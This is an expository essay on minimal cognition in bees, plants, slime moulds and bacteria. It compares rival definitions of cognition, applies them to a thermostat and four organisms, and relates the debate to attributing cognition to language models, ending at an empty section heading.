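# Minimal cognition in bees, plants and slime moulds, and what the disputes teach about attributing cognition to AI

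## The organisms, the terms and how the dispute began

Minimal cognition is the simplest set of capacities that would justify calling a system cognitive. The phrase also names the search for that set by biologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists. Most of them accept that cognition involves mechanisms such as learning, memory and decision-making, and that these make behaviour flexible. They disagree about how much of this a system needs to count as cognitive, and whether it needs a nervous system.

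The disputed cases all look like learning. A honeybee that has tasted sugar while smelling an odour will later extend its tongue in response to the odour alone. Some researchers report that pea seedlings come to act in anticipation of light, and that slime moulds stop responding to a harmless stimulus. A large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, can improve at a task after being given a few worked examples, even though the network's numerical weights do not change (engineers call this in-context learning). The question is what would justify the further claim that any of these organisms or models is cognitive.

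### The organisms

A honeybee's brain fills about one cubic millimetre and holds roughly a million neurons. *Arthropod spatial cognition* counts about 810,000 in a worker, including some 430,000 in the optic lobes, which process input from the eyes. A fruit fly has around 100,000, and one minute wasp has only 215 brain neurons that contain a nucleus, yet insects of that size still fly, mate and search for hosts. Bees suit laboratory work because researchers can expose a living bee's brain and record from identified neurons while the bee learns to extend its proboscis, or tongue, to an odour. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* describes this method. Many of the experiments on problem-solving use bumblebees, which are close relatives of honeybees.

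Peas and Mimosa are aneural, meaning they have no neurons. Mimosa became a favourite subject because its leaves close when touched, fast enough to watch. Peas move mostly by growing, so an experimenter has to wait much longer to see what a seedling does.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends its feeding stage as one giant cell with millions of nuclei. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of research on the organism, gives its maximum size as 900 square centimetres and its top speed as five centimetres an hour. The cell forms a network of tubes behind a fan-shaped front, and its fluid contents flow back and forth through the tubes every one to five minutes. Food makes the nearby part of the cell pulse faster and soften, so more fluid flows in that direction, while light and certain salts stiffen it. A fragment cut from the cell reorganises within minutes into an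 independent clone.

*Stentor roeselii* is also a single cell, but a very small one. It is a trumpet-shaped ciliate, a microbe with rows of beating hairs called cilia. It fixes its narrow end to a water plant or a bit of debris, surrounds its lower half with a tube of mucus, and uses the cilia around its wide end to draw food toward its mouth.

### Four claims, and the terms they need

People who argue about these organisms are often defending or attacking different claims. A system behaves flexibly if it adjusts its behaviour to suit its circumstances. Physarum does this when it flows toward sugar and draws back from light, and this response may depend only on present conditions. A system learns if past events change how it responds to the same stimulus in the same surroundings. Whether it is cognitive or intelligent is a further judgement, for which researchers use rival definitions. Whether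 it is conscious, in the sense of having any experience at all, is a separate question.

These claims are easily conflated. According to Gizmodo, the biologist Monica Gagliano and others argued that plants must be conscious because they can learn and show other forms of intelligence. That inference assumes that nothing can learn without being conscious, which the plant-learning experiments do not show. The biologist Lincoln Taiz, who led a published reply, disputed that plants are conscious but did not deny that they are intelligent.

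Learning comes in several kinds, some of which demand much more of an organism than others. Habituation is a learned decline in response to a repeated harmless stimulus. Someone who moves into a house beside a railway may be startled by the first few trains but no longer react to them a week later. Habituation differs from fatigue, in which the body can no longer produce the response, and from sensory adaptation, in which the sense organ stops passing on the signal. The new resident still jumps at the sound of a dropped plate, which shows that they can still hear and be startled.

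Sensitization is a general rise in responsiveness after a strong stimulus. For example, a driver who has just escaped a collision flinches for the next hour at unrelated sounds, such as a slammed door. Neither sensitization nor habituation requires an association between stimuli. Both need only simple mechanisms, and *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for each.

Associative learning is a change in behaviour that depends on one event having been paired with another. Its best-known form is classical conditioning, which *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* explains through Ivan Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a dog salivate without any training, so food is the unconditioned stimulus. A bell at first means nothing to the dog; it is the conditioned stimulus. After the two have come together often enough, the bell alone brings on salivation. A household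 cat that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin opener has gone through the same process. But if the cat ran to the kitchen at any noise whatever, sensitization would explain its behaviour just as well, and for this reason experimenters who want to show conditioning have to show that the pairing made the difference. (Psychologists use a different term, operant conditioning, where an animal links its own action to an outcome, such as pressing a lever to get food.)

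The last term is representation, an internal state that stands for something else and can be wrong about it. A person who looks for their keys on the hook by the door when the keys are in a coat pocket is acting on a mistaken representation of where the keys are. Some definitions of cognition require representations, and others do not.

### Jennings and the single cell

Much of this vocabulary was already in use in 1906, when the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings published *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*. He wanted to know whether an individual cell always reacts the same way to the same stimulus. Stentor was convenient for this because it stays in one place and an observer can follow it continuously.

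Jennings first directed a fine jet of water at the cell. It contracted into its tube at once and extended again about half a minute later. When he repeated the jet, it did not contract. Fatigue seemed an unlikely explanation, because the cell had contracted only once, and under stronger stimuli Stentor would go on contracting for an hour or more. The cell had not stopped sensing the stimulus either. When he touched a cell repeatedly with a glass rod, it stopped contracting but began to bend away. Having ruled out both explanations, he concluded that the first reaction had changed the organism, and that the change resembled the way a larger animal stops flinching at a harmless noise.

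His second experiment used a dense cloud of carmine, a red powder. Stentor kept feeding at first, then bent to one side, usually more than once. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia and threw them off, and if that failed, it contracted into its tube. When it came out and met the carmine again, it contracted immediately instead of repeating the earlier reactions, and this interested Jennings most. It went on contracting this way for ten or fifteen minutes, until it broke its attachment, swam off and built a new tube elsewhere. The stimulus had stayed the same throughout, so he attributed the five different reactions to at least five different internal states.

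Jennings saw no difference in principle between this change and learning in higher animals, since in both the response after experience was more effective than the one before. He noted that the change seemed to last only a very short time, though nobody had properly measured how long. He did not claim that Stentor perceived that one reaction had failed and another was due. A mechanism that moved to the next response whenever irritation persisted would produce the same sequence without any such perception. More than a century later, a team from Dartmouth and Harvard Medical School confirmed the behaviour, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

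Jennings took intelligence to be the modification of behaviour to fit experience, and he found its beginnings in single cells, with no clear line between them and the higher animals. He treated consciousness as a separate question, and thought that no observation or experiment could show whether an Amoeba felt anything. He wrote that if an Amoeba were as large as a whale, people might still find it useful to attribute hunger and desire to it, as they do to a dog, and that doing so might even save their lives.

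### Plant neurobiology and its critics

The argument about plants resumed a century later, this time over anatomy. Researchers founded a Society for Plant Neurobiology in 2005, and the following year *Plant neurobiology* (Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues, 2006) set out the programme. It described plant behaviour as coordinated across the whole organism by an integrated signalling system. The system's components included long-distance electrical signals, chemicals that also occur in animal nervous systems, and the transport of the growth hormone auxin in vesicles, small membrane packets like those in which neurons store their transmitters.

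Thirty-six plant scientists replied in a letter, *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?* (Alpi, Amrhein and colleagues, 2007), that there is no evidence for neurons, synapses or a brain in plants. Much of the letter deals with auxin. Supporters of the new field had likened the cells that carry it to chains of neurons, and auxin itself to a neurotransmitter. The signatories answered that neurotransmitters do not travel from cell to cell over long distances, and that the evidence for auxin in vesicles was weak. They also argued that if plasmodesmata, the fine channels that join neighbouring plant cells, couple the cells electrically, a neurotransmitter-like messenger between them is unnecessary.

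The critics acknowledged that plant cells produce action potentials, the brief electrical pulses familiar from nerves, and have voltage-gated ion channels and substances similar to neurotransmitters. But they rejected the step from shared molecules to shared structures, which they put down to "superficial analogies and questionable extrapolations". Their case on the anatomy is strong, but it does not settle whether plants learn, because a learning experiment can succeed or fail whatever the tissue looks like, and they do not discuss any such experiments in their letter.

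In May 2009 the society voted to change its name to Plant Signaling and Behavior, saying it wanted to expand its view. The dispute then moved beyond the name. Hou's *Botanists Say Plants Are Not Conscious* covers a later paper led by Taiz, one of the 2007 signatories, which argued that plants neither need nor have evolved consciousness, feelings or intentions.

### Basal cognition

Meanwhile, work on slime moulds and bacteria was growing. Reid traces much of the interest in Physarum to a short paper by Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues, who let the organism fill a maze and placed food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube connected the food, which they called "a primitive intelligence".

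In 2021, Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues gave research of this kind a common name, basal cognition, in *Reframing cognition*, the introduction to a two-part journal issue. The approach looks for the evolutionary roots of cognition in cells and in organisms with simple nervous systems or none. They argued that other life sciences study a function by looking at how simpler and earlier organisms carry it out, and that the cognitive sciences should do the same. They broke cognition down into a toolkit of capacities that researchers can examine more or less independently, including perception, memory, learning, decision-making, communication and valence (treating things as good or bad for the organism).

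Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, contrast this evolutionary approach with a definition-first one, in which philosophers fix a criterion and then sort organisms by it. They prefer the evolutionary approach because it produces hypotheses that experiments can test. But a biologist who uses it to compare memory in a bacterium with memory in a bee has already decided to call both memory, and sceptics question that decision.

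### Simulated agents and language models

The phrase "minimally cognitive behavior" was used earlier in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots. Randall Beer used it in 1996 for the simplest behaviour that raises questions of cognitive interest. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses one of his examples in detail. A simulated agent moves left and right while objects fall toward it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed a network of 14 artificial neurons, whose connection strengths Beer set by simulated evolution over 80 generations. On 10,000 random trials, the best agent averaged 97 per cent on a score based on how close it came to circles and how far it kept from diamonds. It moved under each object and scanned back and forth across it, then either narrowed its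 scans until it was centred under a circle or moved well away from a diamond.

The agent doesn't need to learn during its lifetime, as its connection strengths stay fixed once evolution has set them. It can still sort objects into categories, which many people would have thought required internal representations. In *Approaching Minimal Cognition*, Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern credit Beer with popularising the term "minimal cognition". He built the agents to make arguments about cognition more concrete, and they stress that he was not trying to say where cognition begins. Later writers have used the term for the point where cognition begins, so people can use the same phrase with quite different aims.

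The wider debate about AI began with systems far larger than Beer's. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, present it as the latest extension of the term "cognition", which psychologists had been applying more widely for over a century, first to primates, birds and dolphins, then to bees and octopuses, and in the past decade to plants, bacteria and slime moulds. They read this history as an endorsement of what they call the cognition thesis, that cognition can emerge from many structurally different systems if they are arranged in the right way.

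The thesis concerns what is possible. Someone can accept it and still hold that no plant or language model has the right arrangement, and Voudouris and colleagues leave it to cognitive science to work out what that arrangement is. Accepting it does mean giving up the objection that a candidate is made of the wrong material. But the thesis doesn't justify inferring cognition from shared names. Engineers call the units of a language model neurons, which is no better evidence of cognition than the use of "synapses" for plants, to which Alpi and colleagues objected.

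Language models make the question pressing because they do so well on behavioural tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, and false-belief tests, which check whether a subject can keep track of someone else's mistaken belief. But they can fail after small changes to a problem, and when they act as agents, their actions sometimes don't fit well with what they write. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that they have rich internal representations and can learn in context, but denies that they have human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness. It credits them with functional understanding, which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. A biologist could reasonably ask whether a bee has functional understanding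 in this sense.

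## Definitions of cognition proposed as criteria

An agreed definition of cognition could settle such questions, but researchers have proposed at least six families of definition, which classify the same organism differently. A useful check is to apply each one to a household thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat is cognitive, so a definition that includes it needs either another condition or a good argument for accepting the result.

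### Sensorimotor coordination

*Principles of Minimal Cognition* (van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, 2006) defines the simplest form of cognition as sensorimotor coordination, in which an organism senses its surroundings and moves according to what it senses. Van Duijn and colleagues were looking for a position between two existing views. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had argued that every living thing is cognitive, because it keeps producing its own parts (which they called autopoiesis) and adjusts to its surroundings while doing so. Van Duijn and colleagues objected that if cognition is simply life, the word explains nothing further and doesn't distinguish a rabbit from a carrot. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators had restricted cognition to organisms with nervous systems. This seemed too narrow, because what matters about a nervous system is presumably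 what it does, and a bacterium can do a version of that with proteins.

Their example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims by rotating about six whip-like flagella. When the flagella turn anticlockwise, the cell runs forward for up to a few seconds. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles for about a tenth of a second and changes direction by 60 degrees on average. The cell is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with the recent past. Some 8,000 receptors bind attractants and repellents, and a chain of proteins passes the signal to the flagella within milliseconds. A slower set of reactions adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors and removes them over seconds to minutes, so the number of tags reflects how much attractant there was a few seconds ago. The cell tumbles less often if there is more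 attractant now, and more often if there is less. It therefore drifts toward food in a biased random walk, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

The same bacterium also adjusts to its surroundings when it digests lactose. It normally lives on glucose, and the lac operon, a cluster of genes for using lactose, stays inactive until glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful. Van Duijn and colleagues count this response as ordinary metabolism, since switching on the genes changes the chemical reactions that make up the cell's metabolism. They count chemotaxis as cognitive, since it changes where the cell is and therefore which reactions its surroundings can support.

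Moreno's group had already argued that the movement of a bacterium's flagella can be described equally well as a change in its metabolic pathways. The reply was that the signalling system depends on metabolism but has its own organisation, much as a brain does. This is a good answer to the claim that cognition requires neurons, but it doesn't prevent the definition from including too much. *Differentiating animality from agency* (2006) describes a demarcation problem for any account based on coupling perception and action: which systems are agents, and why? A thermostat couples sensing with action, as do certain oil droplets mentioned by Brancazio and colleagues, which can find the shortest path through a maze by following a chemical gradient.

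Van Duijn and colleagues can exclude both, since they also require the sensorimotor mechanism to be part of a self-producing, metabolising system. This condition is reasonable, but it means that the thermostat fails because it is not alive, and sensorimotor coordination only helps to sort living things from one another. Even among living things, plants are hard to classify. A root that grows toward nutrients changes the plant's position relative to its food, as swimming does for a bacterium, but it does so by building tissue, which is metabolism. We cannot tell from the contrast with the lac operon whether growth should count as sensorimotor coordination or only as metabolism.

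### The biogenic approach

The biogenic approach to defining cognition starts from what living things do to stay alive rather than from human thought. Lyon, who proposed the approach in 2006, defined cognition in *Of what is “minimal cognition” the half-baked version?* (2020) as the mechanisms an organism has for becoming familiar with features of its environment, valuing them and interacting with them productively to meet its basic needs, above all survival, growth and reproduction. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, quote this as an operational definition for basal cognition.

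The 2021 basal cognition papers turned this idea into their toolkit of capacities, which also includes anticipation and behaviour itself. The list can describe an organism in some detail, but it is a criterion only if it comes with a rule for how many of the capacities an organism needs. Applying it to bacteria is also circular because, as Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims note, the list is based on capacities that researchers had already observed in them. This keeps the list from favouring animals, but it also guarantees that bacteria qualify.

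Critics worry more that the definition is too broad. Dodig-Crnkovic (2022), in *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo*, summarises the biogenic view of cognition as the ability to register information, get what is needed for survival, get rid of what is not, remember important experiences and act purposefully, and says that a single cell does all of this. Di Primio and colleagues had complained in 2000 that "seeing cognition everywhere is virtually equivalent to seeing it nowhere in particular" (quoted by van Duijn and colleagues).

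A defender can answer that a function may occur in every living thing without being the same as life, as DNA repair does. Lyon similarly treats cognition as a function that organisms need to live. This deals with the objection that the word "cognition" becomes empty, but it does not explain why a bacterium's response to sugar and a bee's memory of a flower should count as the same function. Supporters of basal cognition rely on evolution to explain that.

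Lyon also objects to the phrase "minimal cognition" because some researchers who use it imply that an organism alive today has something less than full cognition, without saying what full cognition is. Lyon suspects that researchers in no other part of biology make claims of this kind. The objection also covers the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's term "proto-cognition", which suggests a stage before cognition.

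Others have defended the phrase "minimal cognition". Lee, in *What is cognitive about ‘plant cognition’?*, points out that biologists can call a cell a minimal living system without implying that it is any less alive. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, makes the same comparison with the "minimal cell" of synthetic biology. This defence works for anyone who uses "minimal" to mean the simplest case, but not for the people Lyon is criticising, who think that bacteria have an incomplete kind of cognition.

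### The argument from evolutionary continuity

There is an evolutionary argument for studying simple organisms. Humans and bees descend from ancestors that had no nervous system. Natural selection modifies what organisms already have, and it tends to preserve whatever helps them survive and reproduce. The components of nervous systems fit this pattern. *On Having No Head* points out that ion channels, neurotransmitters and gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) are all ancient, and that neurons mainly added speed. Simple organisms also face many of the same problems as complex ones. As Reid argues, their world is no safer or more uniform than an animal's, so they stand to gain just as much from detecting and storing information. Some of the capacities that make up complex cognition, or the mechanisms behind them, therefore probably began in much simpler organisms. On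 this view, the study of cognition should start with these shared capacities and work up from there.

This is sound as advice about where to look, and it has a good precedent. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr once wrote that the search for corresponding genes in any but close relatives was "quite futile". But in the 1980s geneticists found that the Hox genes, first identified in fruit flies, occur in many groups of animals and help lay out the body from front to back. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims use this history to argue that critics should not dismiss basal cognition in advance.

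The gradual evolution of cognition from simpler capacities does not show that those capacities are cognition too, although some supporters draw this stronger conclusion. A bat's wing evolved by small steps from a limb used for walking or climbing, but that limb was not a simple wing. The lack of a sharp boundary also does not show that there is no difference, since day differs from night even though dusk is gradual. Godfrey-Smith holds that cognition "shades off" into basic processes such as metabolism, but one can accept this and still deny that metabolism is cognitive.

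The stronger argument also proves too much. Life presumably arose by degrees from chemistry, so if gradual descent were enough to extend cognition back to the first cells, there would be no reason to stop there. Chis-Ciure and Levin go further and suggest that cognition might begin in molecular networks or even in materials. Someone who finds that implausible has a reason to reject the inference from gradual descent.

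Living organisms are also difficult to use as evidence about ancestors. *E. coli*, Physarum and the pea are distant relatives of bees, not their ancestors, and their lineages have been evolving for just as long. If two of these organisms share a capacity, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately, as birds and bats did with flight. Physarum, for instance, generally avoids the slime trail it leaves behind, and according to Reid the trail serves as a spatial memory outside the organism's body. There is little reason to think that a bee remembers a flower in a similar way.

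The philosopher Carrie Figdor has pressed this objection. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, she argues that cognitive functions evolve together with the biological structures that carry them out, so researchers cannot simply transfer the name of a function from one lineage to another. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that cognitive terms are justified only if they lead to discoveries that other descriptions would not. This is a fair test of whether a comparison is useful, but different kinds of things can also be usefully compared. Related sets of genes, for example, help to build both a crab and a mole. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims stress that finding what organisms have in common is only the first step toward explaining how they came to differ.

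### Regulation of the system's own viability

A thermostat's target temperature matters to the people in the room but does not affect whether the thermostat continues to exist. Barandiaran and Moreno build on this point in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed toward some final condition. They called it teleological if the system also used negative feedback, acting to reduce the gap between its present state and the target, as a thermostat does. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that by this standard all machines have the purpose of running down, since that is the final state they reach. Because Wiener and his colleagues defined purpose only by how an observer could interpret behaviour, they could not say which goals belonged to the system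 itself.

Barandiaran and Moreno find such goals in living things. A cell's membrane keeps certain chemicals at the concentrations the cell's reactions need, and those reactions produce the membrane. If chemicals stop crossing the membrane, the cell soon ceases to exist. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell regardless of anyone's interpretation. Some organisms can also detect when they are drifting toward danger and act to correct it. In *Adaptivity*, Barandiaran and Moreno argue that this requires a regulatory subsystem as well as a metabolism.

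They do not think staying alive in this way is enough for cognition. They point out that the opposite of cognitive success is closer to coma, madness or incoherent behaviour than to death or illness. One of their examples is a dog that barks at its owner, whom it normally greets, because he smells different that day. The barking serves no obvious bodily need and seems to come from the disruption of a habit.

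This leads them to locate cognition in the nervous system, whose activity depends more on its own previous states and on the senses than on the chemistry that sustains it. Patterns of neural activity produce behaviour, which helps to keep those patterns going, and over time the patterns come to depend on one another. On this view, cognition appears when the need to preserve these interdependent patterns becomes the main influence on how the nervous system regulates itself. Bacteria, slime moulds and plants do not qualify, even though they maintain themselves.

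One can object, as van Duijn and colleagues did to Moreno's earlier work, that this definition confuses one way of performing a function with the function itself. But Barandiaran and Moreno do not claim that neurons are special as a material. An organism without them could in principle qualify if its signals were as independent of its metabolism as neural signals are. A more serious problem is that the definition is hard to apply. Barandiaran and Moreno acknowledge that nobody had studied the overall organisation of brain activity on the scale it requires, so it is uncertain whether even bees qualify.

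Šekrst keeps the emphasis on viability but drops the nervous system. To count as minimally cognitive, a system has to meet four conditions:

- It uses feedback to regulate its behaviour when its environment changes.
- It actively keeps its essential variables, such as nutrient flow, within the limits it needs to go on existing. (The term comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby.)
- Its past interactions with the environment change how it is built or how it behaves.
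- It is plastic over more than one time scale, in a way that prepares it for future conditions.

Šekrst offers these conditions as a threshold that separates the simplest cognitive systems from merely reactive ones, not as necessary and sufficient conditions for cognition in general. The requirement that the past help regulate viability is meant to exclude mere traces. A bent branch shows that something once pushed it, but the bend does not help keep the tree alive, so it is not a memory.

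Šekrst discusses an experiment on the wood-decaying fungus *Phanerochaete velutina* whose result can be interpreted in two ways. Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy let the fungus grow from one block of wood across soil to another, then moved the original block to fresh soil. New growth came mainly from the side that had faced the second block. The fungus may have retained the direction of the food, or there may have been more living threads on that side to regrow. Šekrst mentions the second possibility and knows of no independent replication, but argues that a lasting structural bias toward past food is exactly what memory is. On that definition, it is hard to see what result could have shown that the fungus had reacted to the food without remembering it.

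A related objection is that the definition counts ordinary acclimation as cognition. In another experiment, 19 species of soil fungi received a mild heat shock at 35 °C and later a stronger one at 40 °C. Eight of them grew better under the second shock than fungi that had not had the first. Some biologists see this as a purely physiological adjustment. Šekrst accepts that physiology and cognition may lie on a continuum, but holds that the conditions on history and anticipation still separate memory from simple reaction. Those conditions may not be enough to exclude immunity, which few people would call cognition. A person's immune system responds to infection, helps keep the body alive, retains the effects of past infections and is better prepared for the next one.

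### Representations with content that can be wrong

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa defend a much stricter definition, which Lee reconstructs as computation over representations that have non-derived content. A road map has derived content, since its lines stand for roads only because of how people make and use maps. Someone's belief that the road is closed has non-derived content, since it is about the road without anyone else having to interpret it.

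In a 2018 paper, Adams set out three conditions on the representations required for cognition, which Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise. They must be about objects or states of affairs, and they must represent these under particular aspects. For example, a child may know that the man next door owns a dog without knowing that her dentist does, even if they are the same man. The representations must also be capable of being false. Adams argues that biologists who say plants and cells "learn" or "decide" are using the words in a different sense, though he does not deny that plants and cells do impressive things.

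One reason for this definition is that cognition is supposed to explain behaviour, so it should not be defined as just a kind of behaviour. A biologist who says that a plant forages well because it is cognitive, and that it is cognitive because it forages well, has explained nothing. Defenders also point to cognitive science's success in explaining abilities such as language learning by positing internal representations.

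Requiring that a system be capable of error does not by itself exclude the thermostat. A lamp placed beside it will make it switch off the heating in a cold room, and it is natural to say it has got the temperature wrong. But it is wrong only by the standards of the people who installed it. So excluding the thermostat depends on the requirement of non-derived content, and philosophers disagree about where such content comes from.

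Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo, who defend plant cognition, reply that Adams begs the question, because one cannot refute theories of cognition that do without representations by assuming that representations are necessary. They prefer to define cognition as adaptive, flexible and sophisticated interaction with the environment, through which an organism maintains its autonomy. Their charge is fair, but it also applies to their own definition, which assumes that representations are unnecessary. Lee expects a stalemate on this question, and accepts for the sake of argument that there is not enough evidence of the right kind of representation in plants.

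Chis-Ciure and Levin try instead to answer Adams by his own criterion. In planarian flatworms, which can regrow their heads, a stable electrical pattern across the tissues determines how many heads the animal will grow if it is injured. Experimenters can change the pattern so that it specifies a number of heads other than the worm's current number. The pattern therefore seems to stand for something that does not yet exist. But it works more like a building plan than a belief, because a plan for two heads is not false when the worm has one. Chis-Ciure and Levin also describe cases in which tissues misread the pattern and develop abnormally. This comes closer to error, but it does not show that the pattern represents the worm under one aspect and not another.

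That condition is hard to test in any creature that cannot talk. Experimenters can show that a bee treats a blue flower as a source of sugar, but it is much harder to show how the bee represents the flower, if it does at all.

### Learning

Jennings's view of intelligence makes learning of any kind the threshold. This criterion is practical because experimenters know how to test for learning. But even habituation would meet it, so many researchers look for associative learning instead.

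A chemotactic bacterium does poorly by either standard. The methyl groups on its receptors retain a trace of the last few seconds, but they produce sensory adaptation. While the concentration stays constant, the receptors reset and the cell returns to its usual mixture of runs and tumbles. Van Duijn and colleagues quote a comparison with the human sense of smell, which also stops registering a constant odour. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, who found clear limitations in the evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms, including results that others could not fully replicate.

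Some critics say that associative learning is too low a threshold for cognition. Comparative psychologists often contrast cognition with "merely associative" learning, so behaviour cited as evidence of cognition in a plant may be used to argue against it in a crow. Nicola Clayton, who studies animal cognition, distinguishes associative mechanisms from flexible problem-solving that an animal can transfer to new situations. If conditioning is sufficient for cognition, a handful of interacting genes could also qualify. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a 2025 study by Pigozzi and colleagues, who simulated gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. They repeatedly stimulated one node of a network together with another that already produced a response. Afterwards, stimulating the first node alone produced the response, as Pavlov's bell did.

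The bee researcher Lars Chittka replies that no clear line separates conditioning from cognition. He points out that the neural circuits that support simple associations can also support rule learning and even solving the XOR problem, in which an animal must respond to either of two cues but not to both together. An animal can't solve this by adding up the values of the cues, because two good cues would look better than one. This makes it doubtful that evolution added a separate cognitive layer on top of associative learning. But it does not show that everything capable of conditioning can also solve XOR, so the simulated gene networks would have to pass that test separately.

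Requiring associative learning may also set the threshold too high. An organism might solve difficult problems with abilities it was born with, without needing to learn. Smith-Ferguson and Beekman, whose work Brancazio and colleagues introduce, suggest that Physarum relies on habituation and sensitization, and that its other mechanisms may make associative learning unnecessary. If so, we could learn from a failure to condition Physarum how it lives, but not how well it deals with its environment.

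### Goal-directed search

The biologist Michael Levin, with Chris Fields, defines cognition as competence at moving through a space of possible states toward a goal. The definition extends far beyond ordinary behaviour, because the space may be the physical one in which an animal walks or swims, the set of shapes a body could take, or the set of genes a cell could have active. Levin takes his account of intelligence from the psychologist William James, who described it as the ability to reach the same end by different means when circumstances change. An embryo that develops normally after an experimenter rearranges its parts would show intelligence in this sense.

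Chis-Ciure and Levin turn this into a number. They estimate what it would cost to reach the goal by a random walk, divide this by what it costs the organism, and take the logarithm to base 10:

search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of random search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

If a random walk would take 10,000 units of energy and the organism uses 100, the ratio is 100 and the score is its base-10 logarithm, 2. An organism that did no better than chance would score 0. In models of two real cases, with assumptions chosen to underestimate the organisms, an amoeba moving toward a chemical is about 200 times as efficient as a random walk, a score of about 2.3. For planarian flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium, the advantage is about 10²¹, a score of 21.

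This approach replaces an argument about words with a measurement, and it allows comparisons between systems that have nothing else in common. But the observer has to choose the space and the form of blind search, and these choices affect the score. The more wrong turnings the space contains, the worse a random walk does, and the higher the score for anything that avoids them. Very simple systems can also score well. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl gets there much faster than one that moves at random, and a room with a thermostat reaches its target temperature much faster than one where someone switches the heating on and off by tossing a coin.

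Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that cognitive descriptions are relative to an observer. They treat such descriptions as claims, to be tested by experiment, about which tools work best for predicting and influencing a system. They present their measure as one of intelligence in particular. Because the measure is a matter of degree, they can allow that simple devices score above zero, but it cannot serve as a threshold unless someone specifies what score is high enough. James's standard is more helpful here because it excludes an ordinary thermostat, which has only one way of warming a room and no alternative if the boiler fails.

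### The criteria applied to five cases

The table applies each definition to the thermostat and to four organisms. The entries for the pea rely partly on findings that Lee reviews. Pea roots grow more in soil where nutrients are increasing than in soil with a higher but steady level, and pea plants can delay their response to a touch until conditions are right. Experimenters have reported associative learning in peas, but the result has been difficult to repeat.

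| Criterion | Thermostat | Chemotactic bacterium | Physarum | Pea plant | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor coordination in a living system | No, but only because it is not alive | Yes | Yes | Unclear, as it moves mostly by growing | Yes |
| Biogenic capacities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most of the list | Yes |
| Self-maintaining neural activity | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Šekrst's four viability conditions | No, it has feedback only | Doubtful on anticipation | Probably | Probably | Yes |
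| Non-derived representations | No | No good evidence | No good evidence | No good evidence | Open |
| Associative learning | No | Not shown | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Efficient search | Yes, to some degree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bee meets most of the definitions and might meet all of them. The split between definitions is clearest for the bacterium, and more data would probably not change it. Biologists understand bacterial chemotaxis in great detail, so people who disagree about whether it is cognitive are mostly disagreeing about the definition. For the pea and Physarum, however, some entries in the table depend on disputed experiments. A convincing demonstration of associative learning in peas would change one entry, but it would not persuade Adams that peas are cognitive, because he would still ask whether they had representations.

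In the biogenic row, the living cases among the five count as cognitive and the others do not. These cases therefore cannot show what the definition adds to the concept of life, though it may still be correct.

The thermostat is harder to exclude than the table suggests. Some models record when people turn up the heating and, after a week or two, start warming the house before anyone gets up. A thermostat like this uses feedback, changes its behaviour based on its past, and prepares for the future, so it meets three of Šekrst's four conditions. Arguably, it has also learned to associate the time of day with a warmer setting. But it has no stake in the outcome, since it works just as well in a cold house. The definitions that exclude it most firmly require a system to maintain itself, or to have states whose meaning does not come from its users.

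Whether self-maintenance deserves this much weight is disputed. Patrick McGivern, an editor of the collection that Brancazio and colleagues introduce, considers the maze-solving oil droplets and finds it hard to justify calling living systems genuinely cognitive while treating non-living systems that behave similarly as mere models of cognition. He would rather understand minimal cognition very broadly than limit it to living things. Barandiaran and Moreno would answer that reaching the end of the maze is neither good nor bad for the droplet.

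## Whether the word "cognition" adds anything to the biology

McGivern, Barandiaran and Moreno could agree about every movement the oil droplet makes and still disagree about whether to call it cognitive. The same can happen with a plant. In 2010 James Cahill and colleagues compared velvetleaf plants growing alone with others growing beside a competitor. The plants growing alone spread their roots as widely as they could, wherever the nutrients were, while those with a neighbour held their roots back by an amount that depended on where the nutrients were. Lee cites this as an example of decision-making. Another botanist might accept all the measurements and prefer to say that the plant regulates its growth.

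Not all disputes over words are empty. Someone who learns that a whale is a mammal and not a fish can infer that it breathes air and feeds its young on milk. If calling a plant cognitive supports similar inferences, the label could turn out to be wrong, and accepting it might change which experiment a botanist does next. Otherwise, botanists who disagree about the label disagree only about how to use the word.

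### The honorific objection

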